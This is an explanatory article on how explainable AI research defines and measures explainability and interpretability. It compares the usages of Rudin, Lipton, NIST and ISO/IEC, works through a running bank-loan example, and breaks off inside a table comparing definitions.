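# How researchers define and operationalise explainability in artificial intelligence

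## What explainability is about and how a concept becomes a measurement

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its subject is explainability, which is roughly how far people can understand why a system produces its outputs. Some researchers prefer the word "interpretability", and researchers disagree over whether the two words mean the same thing. The field exists because many AI systems give answers without reasons that a person could check, including in lending and medical diagnosis.

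### Why an accurate model can be opaque

When a programmer writes a program by hand, somebody has thought of each of its rules. In machine learning, the developer instead picks a general form of model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the model's outputs match a large set of known cases. The procedure scores the model only on its outputs, so nothing in it favours numbers that a person could interpret. A large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions of these numbers, and a developer can inspect every one and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

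A model can therefore be both accurate and opaque. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. Biologists can compare its predictions with data and rely on its record. But Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs, or why some models do so well on new data.

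Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its details are secret. COMPAS, a commercial model used in the US justice system, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that its full mathematical details are not readily available. Publishing those details would remove that kind of opacity, but publishing the details of a neural network would do little to help people follow it, because the model itself is too complex.

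### Kinds of explanation

A hypothetical bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans. Its four inputs are the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments), missed payments and years in their present job. The model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. One refused applicant, whose debt-to-income ratio is 0.45, wants to know why.

The bank might have avoided the problem by using an interpretable-by-design model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a short list of rules could refuse anyone with many missed payments, then refuse anyone whose debt ratio exceeds a fixed limit, and approve the rest. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. But a model's size matters as much as its form. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes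 a decision tree, a chart of questions that ends in a decision, with thousands of nodes printed on a large poster. The user could see every step but would still be unlikely to understand the decision.

If the bank keeps its black box, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced after the model is built. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output. For this applicant, it might put most of the weight on the debt ratio and a little on years in job. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates an input's number by adding its actual value to every possible combination of the other inputs and taking a weighted average of the resulting changes in the output. With four inputs, each input is added to eight combinations of the other three. SHAP usually replaces the inputs left out with typical values from other people, so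 the numbers depend partly on the choice of comparison group.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, the model would have approved the loan at some lower debt ratio, with everything else the same. This gives the applicant a target but leaves most of the model unexplained. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once (fewer missed payments might also have led to approval), and somebody has to choose among them. In practice, one factor can't always change alone, since a rise in income also lowers the debt ratio.

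A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box. The bank could run all 1,000 applications through its model and train a small decision tree to reproduce the answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, would count this as global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns are present in general. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for one decision, and their example is a rejected loan application. Some surrogates are also local. The method LIME, for example, varies the inputs around a single case and fits a simple model to the black box's answers for those inputs. An explanation drawn from a surrogate may not be true of the black box, because two models can give the same answers by different routes.

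Researchers can also study a neural network's internal parts. They look for units, or patterns of activity across many units, that respond to a recognisable concept, and then alter them to see whether the output changes. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. It examines the network's actual computation, which a surrogate does not, but most of the findings take a specialist to understand and would be of little use to our refused applicant.

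A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write out its reasoning when asked. This explanation is easy to obtain, but it is another output of the model, and training can make it read well without making it match the computation that led to the answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes explanations for such systems in general as often unfeasible or misleading.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

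People wanted explanations from AI systems well before those systems became opaque. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used if-then rules supplied by experts to advise physicians on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. Its makers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the code of the rule under consideration. The team then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify to physicians the questions the program asked. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

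Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example of the WHY and HOW commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule that needs the answer. Under this rule, an infection caught outside the hospital, combined with three findings already established about the organism, would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal that this conclusion serves, and HOW shows the evidence for any of the findings.

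These explanations printed the same rules the program ran on, a property that later methods have struggled to recover. But they left out the reasons behind the rules. One of MYCIN's rules forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but Clancey observes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that none of this appears in the rule. He had tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for them. He attributed this partly to the project's lack of a clear statement of what an explanation was supposed to convey.

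In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compared the situation to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program from medical facts and principles, recorded how it did so, and could use that record to produce justifications. An explanation could now fail by misreporting what the program did, or by reporting it correctly but leaving out why that was reasonable.

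Researchers also considered the person receiving the explanation. MYCIN's makers cite a survey of 200 physicians that ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Kass and Finin were arguing by 1988 that an explanation system needs a model of its user's goals and knowledge.

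The label "explainable AI" appears in the early 2000s, in an army training game. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe a feature that let trainee officers replay a simulated battle, click on any soldier under their command and choose questions about what the platoon was doing. The researchers feared that without this feature, trainees might feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the AI for their own mistakes.

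The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, brought the label into wide use. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals, asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It described the problem as partly a result of AI's success, because the older, readable systems had proved too brittle for the real world and the learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. Its intended end users were people like intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, listed questions such users would want answered, including when the system fails and how to correct an error.

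That aim combines several outcomes, and one can be achieved without the others. A loan officer may understand the bank's model well but be unable to change its decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research in which XAI methods have mainly helped developers with debugging, the original purpose of MYCIN's RULE command, rather than the people DARPA had named. DARPA itself conceded that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was a research challenge, and asked each development team to propose its own evaluation scheme for the first phase.

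### Construct, operationalisation and construct validity

Nobody can observe understanding or trust directly. Social scientists call such a concept a construct, and they call the observable measure used to represent it an operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach brought these terms to computer science, where, they argue, people tend to confuse the concept with its measure.

One of their cases is a school district that wants to know how effective its teachers are. Effectiveness is the construct. The district buys a statistical model, widely used in the United States, that operationalises it as change in pupils' test scores. Inferring teachers' effectiveness from these scores requires assuming that a pupil's score in a subject depends only on the effects of present and past teachers. If some parents pay for private tutors who raise their children's scores, the model attributes the gain to the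 teacher.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the components that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Content validity means that the measure covers every relevant aspect of the concept; test scores fall short because they give no credit to a teacher who keeps a pupil from dropping out. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as the judgement of experienced colleagues who sit in on lessons. Discriminant validity means that the measure isn't picking up something else; test scores may partly reflect the work of private tutors.

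Even a sensible measure can be calculated in a way that gives wrong results. Britain's Universal Credit system measured claimants' monthly income over a rolling one-month period. Jacobs and Wallach, citing a Human Rights Watch report, explain that a claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

The quality of an explanation is also a construct, and it is hard to measure. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) notes that researchers have no correct explanations to compare a new one with, so they measure properties they would like explanations to have. Questionnaire ratings of these properties can be hard to tell apart. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 participants rated explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews on six qualities. Their scores for satisfaction and understandability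 correlated at about 0.99, so the two scales gave almost the same information. The researchers still analysed them separately, partly because each scale was reliable by itself. But reliability only shows that people answer the questions within a scale consistently, not that they judged satisfaction and understandability separately.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much of the evidence for interpretability relied on knowing it when you see it. They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what task they do.

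Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. At the bank, loan officers would review actual refusals, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher would count how many mistaken refusals the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether explanations help with the task the system is meant for.

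Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The results also depend on what the explanations are compared with. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object that most studies use a simple survey to compare the researchers' own explanations with no explanation, when almost any explanation will do better than none on most measures.

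Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model, and scores explanations on it. This is inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy matters. They left open the problem of which proxies suit which real applications.

A few months earlier, DARPA had planned a similar set of levels, with automated checks that developers could run at any time, tests with online crowd workers perhaps monthly, and intensive human trials once a year. DARPA ordered its tests by cost, while Doshi-Velez and Kim match the level to the claim. A researcher who says that explanations help loan officers catch mistakes needs to test people doing that task or one close to it, because counting a model's rules would not support the claim.

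### The decisions a study has to make

Suppose the bank attaches explanations to its refusals, and a researcher wants to find out whether the explanations have made the model explainable. The researcher makes the following decisions in roughly this order, though few studies need every measure in steps 5 to 8.

1. Choose between the words explainability and interpretability, and say in which sense the study uses the one it picks.
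2. Write a definition that some observation could contradict.
3. Name the addressee, who might be the applicant with the 0.45 ratio or the officer who handles the complaint, and state what that person needs the explanation for.
4. Decide what to measure about the explanation itself, without participants, such as whether it matches what the model did.
5. Choose a task that would reveal whether people understand the model.
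6. Decide whether trust is a goal at all, and whether to measure what people say about the model or whether they follow it.
7. Find out whether the explanation lets anyone change an outcome.
8. Decide whether people's feelings about the decision matter to the claim, and how to record them.
9. Check that the measures captured what the definition named.

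## Choosing between the words explainability and interpretability

A researcher who reports that a bank's loan model is "interpretable" could mean that people can read the model itself, that the bank has attached explanations to a model nobody can read, or that refused applicants can work out what the decision means for them. Other researchers would call some or all of these properties "explainability". *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanation methods work, reports three views on how the two terms relate. Some researchers hold that interpretability implies explainability, because a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainability implies interpretability but not the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably.

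### The words as synonyms

In their taxonomy of interpretable AI for several disciplines, Graziani and colleagues give "explainable AI" as another name for interpretability research. Doshi-Velez and Kim come close to the same usage by defining interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", which leaves little for a separate concept of explainability to cover.

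Authors who treat the words as synonyms can draw on the whole literature without sorting it by vocabulary, and much of it concerns the same methods. But suppose one company offers a bank a short list of rules and another offers a neural network with SHAP values attached. If both call their model "interpretable", the bank can't tell from the word that one of the models is a black box.

### Rudin: readable models and explained black boxes

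The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) uses the two words to distinguish these products. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes her definitions. For Rudin, a model is interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or "obeys structural knowledge of the domain". The bank could constrain its model by requiring that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's chances. In Rudin's usage, explainable machine learning means building "a second (posthoc) model" to explain a black box.

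Rudin separates explainability from interpretability because a second model built to explain a black box can't be right about it in every case. If it were, the second model could replace the black box. Suppose a bank's surrogate tree gives the same answer as its black box on 900 of 1,000 applications. For the other 100, the tree explains a decision that the black box didn't make, and even for the 900 it may rely on different inputs. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. A researcher can adopt her vocabulary without accepting that recommendation, although readers who know her work may assume that the researcher accepts both.

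### Lipton: interpretability as the general word

In a paper that first appeared in 2016, Zachary Lipton counts both readable models and after-the-fact accounts as interpretability. He calls the first transparency and the second post-hoc explanation. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe what he includes in each.

Transparency has three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can follow every step from the inputs to the decision, as an officer could with the bank's short list of rules. It is decomposable if each input, adjustable number and calculation makes sense by itself. A scoring formula that subtracts a fixed number of points for each missed payment could be decomposable even with a hundred such terms, too many for anyone to work through in their head. Algorithmic transparency means that people can understand how the training procedure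 works. Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, visualisations, accounts of single decisions and comparisons with similar examples.

The claim "Post-hoc methods do not make a model interpretable" follows from Rudin's definitions but contradicts Lipton's, so a reader can't judge whether it is true without knowing which usage the author follows.

### Explainability or transparency as the general word

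Other authors use explainability as the wider term. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a review of explainable AI in education, treats interpretability, complexity and transparency as concepts within explainability. It also gives two definitions of explainability. The first concerns presenting the reasons for a model's decisions in a way people can understand, and the second concerns explaining the model's entire process from input to output. Telling the applicant with the 0.45 debt ratio that a lower ratio would have led to approval might satisfy the first definition but not the second, because it leaves almost all of the process unexplained.

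*Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, treats transparency as the broader concept and divides it into explainability and interpretability. It defines explainability as giving people information about why a system produced an output, even when they can't understand how it did so. A system is interpretable if a person can understand it correctly and assign meaning to its outputs. This hierarchy reverses Lipton's, in which transparency is one part of interpretability.

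The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people using them to interpret the output. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes separate definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability, and argues that lawmakers should set explicit boundaries between the terms if they intend to use them in regulation. This is reasonable because a company has to know whether it must open up its model or only describe the results. But a legal definition would fix the meaning of the terms only for that law.

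### The NIST report: mechanism and meaning

Broniatowski's report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two terms differently from Rudin. For him, an explanation is a description of the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation is an account of what the output means to a person, given the system's purpose and the person's own goals and values. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

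He works through a longer example about a rejected application to rent a home. The explanation begins by identifying the model as a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Someone with access to those numbers can enter the applicant's details, calculate the probability of a successful tenancy and see that it falls below the cut-off. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and that they should build one. The applicant can use this without knowing about machine learning, but needs to know why landlords care about rental histories.

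Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information in several forms, from the exact wording or number (the verbatim form) to its basic meaning (the gist), and prefer to decide using the least precise form that still separates the options. A physician might see a 5–10% probability of bacterial infection and act on the gist that antibiotics almost certainly won't help. Broniatowski therefore argues that systems should give developers the mechanism, which they need for debugging, and give other users no more detail than their decision requires. He hopes the distinction will also let standards bodies write separate requirements for technical design and for what the system is supposed to do.

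The psychology supports giving different people different amounts of detail, but it does not show that "explanation" and "interpretation" are the right labels for the two kinds of information. In Broniatowski's own example, a person tells the applicant that the landlord rejected them because they have no rental history, and people without one are a higher risk. He classes this as a causal explanation, but it also conveys the kind of meaning he assigns to interpretation.

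Broniatowski's usage also conflicts with Rudin's. A logistic regression with a handful of inputs is a standard example of a model that people can read directly, so Rudin could call it interpretable. Broniatowski uses a list of such a model's numbers as an example of explanation, and thinks the list is likely to confuse a user without training in machine learning.

### The ISO/IEC definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the joint standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* in 2022. The standard, usually cited by its number, 22989, has headings for explainability and transparency in its chapter on trustworthiness, but none for interpretability. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on railway applications, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) quote the standard,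 which defines explainability as a system's ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that humans can follow.

If "express" is read strictly, a short list of rules that returns only the word "refused" would not count as explainable, although Rudin would call the model interpretable. The same reading could allow a black box that printed its most influential inputs beside each refusal, even though nobody could follow how it combined them.

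The standard's "transparency" is a separate property. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, a page from the French telecoms company Orange, summarises it as making appropriate information about the system available to the relevant people. The bank could do this by publishing the sources of its training data and the model's known limitations. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean how easy a model is to follow, which publishing this information would not change.

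ISO/IEC's later *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (TS 6254, 2025) acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent and adopts explainability as its umbrella term. The reason it gives is that companies need guidance on meeting legal requirements, whichever word the requirements use. It redefines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The system no longer has to express anything, so a rule list now qualifies if the audience can understand it. The definition also replaces "humans" with a particular audience, so the same system can be explainable to loan officers but not to applicants.

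ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the same document defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding them. People can reach an interpretation through an explanation or by observing the system directly. Zhong similarly treats explanation as giving meaning to someone else and interpretation as reading meaning for oneself, but adds that a successful explanation in this sense does not guarantee that the recipient will interpret it as intended.

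The draft also allows two kinds of reason: a rationale, which identifies something that affected the system's decision, and a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the black box refused our applicant mainly because of their short time in the job, but the bank's written policy would also refuse anyone with a ratio of 0.45. Citing the policy would be a justification, and the draft would accept it as the basis of an explanation. But it might not satisfy US lending rules, because Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes, requires a lender to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored".

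### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on circuits, the chains of connected parts inside a neural network that carry out a step of its computation. He wanted to distinguish this work from more common methods, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" fits badly with the other definitions. Researchers in this field study the kind of networks that Rudin says are not interpretable, and they analyse them after training, which would put the work among Lipton's post-hoc methods. Broniatowski would call a description of a network's mechanism an explanation. The term therefore names a kind of research, and using it does not imply that the model is readable.

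Researchers also disagree about which work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. One cultural use refers to a particular movement of researchers, and the other covers the whole field of interpretability.

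For example, a researcher might train a small program to read from a language model's internal activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the program succeeds, the information is present in the network, which is enough for the broad technical use. But the network might never rely on that information, so the narrow use also requires evidence that it does. The researcher could provide this by altering the activity and showing that the model's output changes as predicted.

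Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a strict definition with four conditions, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains. The explanation must concern the network itself, leaving aside matters such as how a chatbot picks its next word from the network's predictions. It must also refer to real entities inside the model, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that a test could contradict. The bank's surrogate tree would fail because its branches do not exist inside the black box. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't mean to dismiss other kinds of interpretability research as useless.

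The dispute is partly about credit and community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that much early mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, and that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build systems that handle human language, were largely unaware of it as they studied the insides of their own models. NLP researchers later complained that the mechanistic newcomers overlooked their methods and history, and the newcomers replied that detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the several meanings of "mechanistic" to this divide, and note that traditional NLP researchers have since embraced the broad cultural use.

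Even work that meets the strict definition may explain only part of a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an analysis that identifies a component retrieving facts about Paris. The component may lie on a real causal path to the answer while other paths that the analysis missed also contribute. The review adds that confirming a mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour it produces.

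### How authors and practitioners use the words

Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis (2026), in *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, reviewed published definitions of both words. They broke each definition into semantic units, its smallest pieces of content, and sorted the recurring units under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, for instance, might yield an action (explaining or presenting), a quality (understandable terms) and a recipient (a human). The headings have many subdivisions, and those for context include time pressure and the stakes, which most short definitions leave out.

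The review found that the definitions could not be separated cleanly into two groups. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* describes the concepts as overlapping regions of a larger space, in which definitions also differ in how formal, measurable and specific they are and how much they depend on the user, the field and the situation. This is good evidence that the literature has no agreed distinction between the two terms. It is weaker evidence that authors are confused, because pooled definitions would overlap even if every author distinguished the terms sharply but in different ways, as Rudin and Broniatowski do.

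Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, collected 100 papers that tested explanations with users and listed the most frequent keywords in the papers' definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". All three lists include "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user". Definitions of explanation concentrate on content, with "recommendation" appearing 10 times and "reason" 6 times, and "AI" is not among their keywords. In definitions of XAI, "AI" appears 45 times and "transparency" 8 times. Zhang and colleagues see explainability as a bridge between explanation and XAI, because its definitions share content words such as "feature" with those of explanation and words such as "interpretable" with those of XAI.

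The word "interpretable" appears in the counts because some authors define one disputed word with the other. Otherwise, the counts provide little evidence for choosing between the two. Interpretability was not one of the three terms compared, and Zhang and colleagues searched for it only in a small second round, which added 100 candidate papers to the 1,391 from the first. Word counts also ignore how the words in a sentence relate to each other. "The model helps the user understand the decision" and "the user must understand the model" would produce almost the same counts, although they describe different goals.

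Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in language technology, 10 from industry and 5 from universities, and asked them to define both words. Seven said the words were interchangeable. Yet ten said that explainability refers to explaining a model's output, regardless of its inner workings, and ten said that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, regardless of any particular output. With only 15 people interviewed, at least two must have called the words interchangeable while giving explainability its own meaning.

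The specialists tended to describe explainability as something for the end user and interpretability as the more technical term. Broniatowski's NIST report reverses this, with explanation for technical staff and interpretation for users. A developer who followed the specialists' usual practice and a regulator who followed the report could therefore agree that a system must be "interpretable" but expect nearly opposite things.

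The sample is small, with 15 participants from 94 invitations, and those who took part may care more about the subject than their colleagues do. They also received the questions in advance and could have looked up the definitions. Participants from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics did. Most participants wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers.

### How a definition changes its label

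In their published chapter, Kieser and colleagues used "explainability" where two of their sources used "interpretability". They credited a definition of explainability to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who were defining interpretability. They also showed a diagram of Lipton's scheme with explainability at the top and transparency and interpretability beneath it, although Lipton's general term is interpretability. In a version posted in November 2026, they added footnotes correcting both errors, which they attributed to oversight, and said they had not intended to depart from Lipton.

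The mistake is easy to make, because a definition of interpretability that begins with "the ability to explain" reads like a definition of explainability. It also occurred in a passage warning that authors use these terms interchangeably. Someone who cited the uncorrected chapter would have attributed to Lipton a hierarchy he never proposed, and later authors could have repeated it without reading his paper. The chapter's advice to teachers still holds in substance after the correction, because the chapter's general concept matches Lipton's under another name. The mistake would do more harm in a study that took its measures from Lipton's "interpretability" and applied them only to the chapter's narrower concept of the same name, which refers mainly to post-hoc explanations. Such a study would leave out simulatability, which Lipton includes.

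### How to tell which sense a paper uses

Authors often give a general definition and then use a narrower one, so it helps to test a paper's usage on particular cases. The table applies five usages to three things the bank might produce.

| Usage | A short list of rules that makes the decisions | A small tree trained to imitate the black box | A sentence telling the applicant what the refusal means for them |
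|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability, if it comes from a second model |
| Lipton | Interpretability (transparency) | Interpretability (post-hoc) | Interpretability (post-hoc) |
| Broniatowski | Explanation | Explanation, if it describes the mechanism accurately | Interpretation |
| Most specialists interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability |
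| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Explainability, if the audience grasps the reasons | Explainability, on the same condition | Explainability, on the same condition |

A readable model with no added explanation is usually the most informative case for seeing how a paper uses "interpretable". If the paper would call this model interpretable but not a black box with SHAP values, its usage resembles Rudin's. If it would call both interpretable, it is using the word as an umbrella term, and the next thing to check is whether it says which kind of interpretability it studied.

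Readers can also check what "interpretable" describes. "Interpretable model" usually refers to the model's form, "interpretable explanation" refers to something attached to the model, and "interpretable to clinicians" makes the property depend on a group of people. A paper may switch between these uses without explanation, but the results section can show which meaning applies. An author who counts the rules in a model is treating interpretability as simplicity, even if the introduction defines it differently, and an author who asks people to rate an explanation is measuring their opinion of it.

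When a paper borrows its definition, the reader should check the original for both the wording and the term it defines. For mechanistic work, the reader can look for an experiment in which the researchers changed something inside the network. Without such an experiment, the paper may still be mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but not in the narrow one.

### Whether to keep the words apart

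The best argument for a strict distinction is that the differences between what the two words describe affect people. A surrogate model can misrepresent the decisions of the model it approximates, while a rule list can't, because its rules produce the decisions. A developer looking for a bug also needs different information from an applicant planning what to do next. If one word covers all of this, a company asked for the harder property can supply the easier one, and a reviewer may not notice.

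Those who treat the words as synonyms can accept all of that and still doubt that these two words can convey the distinction. In ordinary English, to interpret and to explain can both mean to make something clear. Readers have also learned different conventions, some of them opposites. The phrase "interpretable, not merely explainable" conveys a precise contrast to readers of Rudin, but readers of the NIST report will take it to mean that the system's outputs make sense to its users.

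The second argument is the better guide to writing because it keeps the useful distinctions. "Interpretable by design" refers to a readable model and "post-hoc" to an account of a black box, and both phrases are hard to misread. "Describes the mechanism" and "tells the applicant what to do next" express Broniatowski's contrast just as clearly. A strict distinction between the two words still makes sense within a law, a standard or a single research team, where one body can fix the meanings and everyone affected can look them up.

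For the bank study, the researcher could use explainability as the general term, in line with the 2025 ISO/IEC document, and write: "We study post-hoc explanations of individual refusals by a black-box model. We do not claim that the model itself is readable." Readers who follow Rudin or Lipton might prefer another word, but they would still know what the study covers.

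## Writing a definition that can be tested

A testable definition lets a researcher say in advance which results would count against it. The definition "An explainable system produces explanations of how it works" is not testable because almost any printout would satisfy it. Many studies offer no definition. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that adjust themselves while they run, found an explicit or implicit definition of explainability in only 56 of 105 studies.

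A definition based on a property of the model, such as having fewer than ten rules, is easy to test. But a model with nine rules written in banking jargon would meet that definition even if an applicant could not understand any of them. Many authors therefore define explainability as a relation between a system and the people who need to understand it. Such a definition can still be tested, just as anyone can check whether a particular person can reach a shelf. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, conclude that no system is explainable in itself, only with respect to certain aspects of it and certain groups of people.

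### The parts of the relation

Bohlender and Köhl begin with a car navigation system that directs a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason for the detour in the system's message log, but the average driver could not. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would probably be enough to explain the detour to the driver.

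They therefore say that something explains an aspect of a system to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect. A representative member has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group. Without this condition, the symbol would not count as an explanation for drivers in general if even one driver had never learned to read a map.

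An explainable system also needs a means of producing explanations. This can be the system itself, another program or a human expert, so a manual written by engineers qualifies. The means has to be able to produce explanations, but nobody has to use it. If a bank owned software that could clearly explain refusals to loan applicants but never switched it on, its loan model would still count as explainable. Bohlender and Köhl acknowledge this gap and planned to address it by adding context to the definition.

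Context covers circumstances such as time pressure and what is at stake. A loan officer might understand a chart given an afternoon but find it useless with two minutes per file. Later authors added a goal, because people can want to understand the same loan refusal for different reasons. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what to change, while one who plans to complain needs to know whether the bank used wrong information.

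### How the published wordings differ

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) developed the same approach for software engineers, who need to write explainability into a system's specification. Their definition includes the context and keeps the demanding condition that an explanation must make any representative of the group understand.

In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that the literature contains several complementary definitions, which differ mainly in what is explained, to whom, by whom and in what context. Their own definition treats these as variables. A system is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, relative to an addressee in a context, if and only if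 there is an explainer who, by giving information, "enables" the addressee to understand that aspect. Read literally, this requires an explainer to give the information, so the bank's unused software would no longer be enough. It does not require the addressee to actually understand, so the definition can still be met if an applicant throws the letter away unread.

Chazette and colleagues argue that defining explainability through understanding makes it measurable, because questionnaires and usability tests for understanding already exist. But a questionnaire that asks people whether they understood records their impression, and Bohlender and Köhl insist that thinking one has understood is not enough.

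In a survey of the field, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear or easy to understand. They added the audience because both which details are suitable and whether they make anything clear depend on who receives them. Their final wording defines an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The AI itself has to produce the explanation, which excludes explanations from a human expert or a manual. The phrase "to make" is ambiguous, because it could describe what the details are meant to do or what they achieve.

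The survey defines explainability by its audience, but it then describes understanding as hard to gauge objectively and suggests that researchers could instead measure how far a method reduces a model's complexity. A study that followed both the definition and the suggestion would measure explainability without consulting the audience.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger compared several of these definitions and proposed a unified version (*In Terms of Explainability*, August 2026). It defines an explanation as a piece of information that "contributes to" a representative's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. They took the phrase "contributes to" from Chazette's later doctoral thesis. They preferred it because one piece of information rarely settles a question, and people usually explain things by going back and forth.

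The verb in a definition of explainability matters a great deal in a trial. Suppose a researcher asks 200 refused applicants which of four changes would have led to approval. Of the 100 who received an explanation, 70 answer correctly, compared with 25 of the 100 who didn't, which is about the number expected from guessing.

| Definition | Did the explanation succeed? |
|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues: makes any representative understand | No, unless the 30 who answered wrongly were unrepresentative |
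| Chazette and colleagues: enables the addressee to understand | Yes for those who answered correctly without guessing; for the rest, it depends on whether they could have understood |
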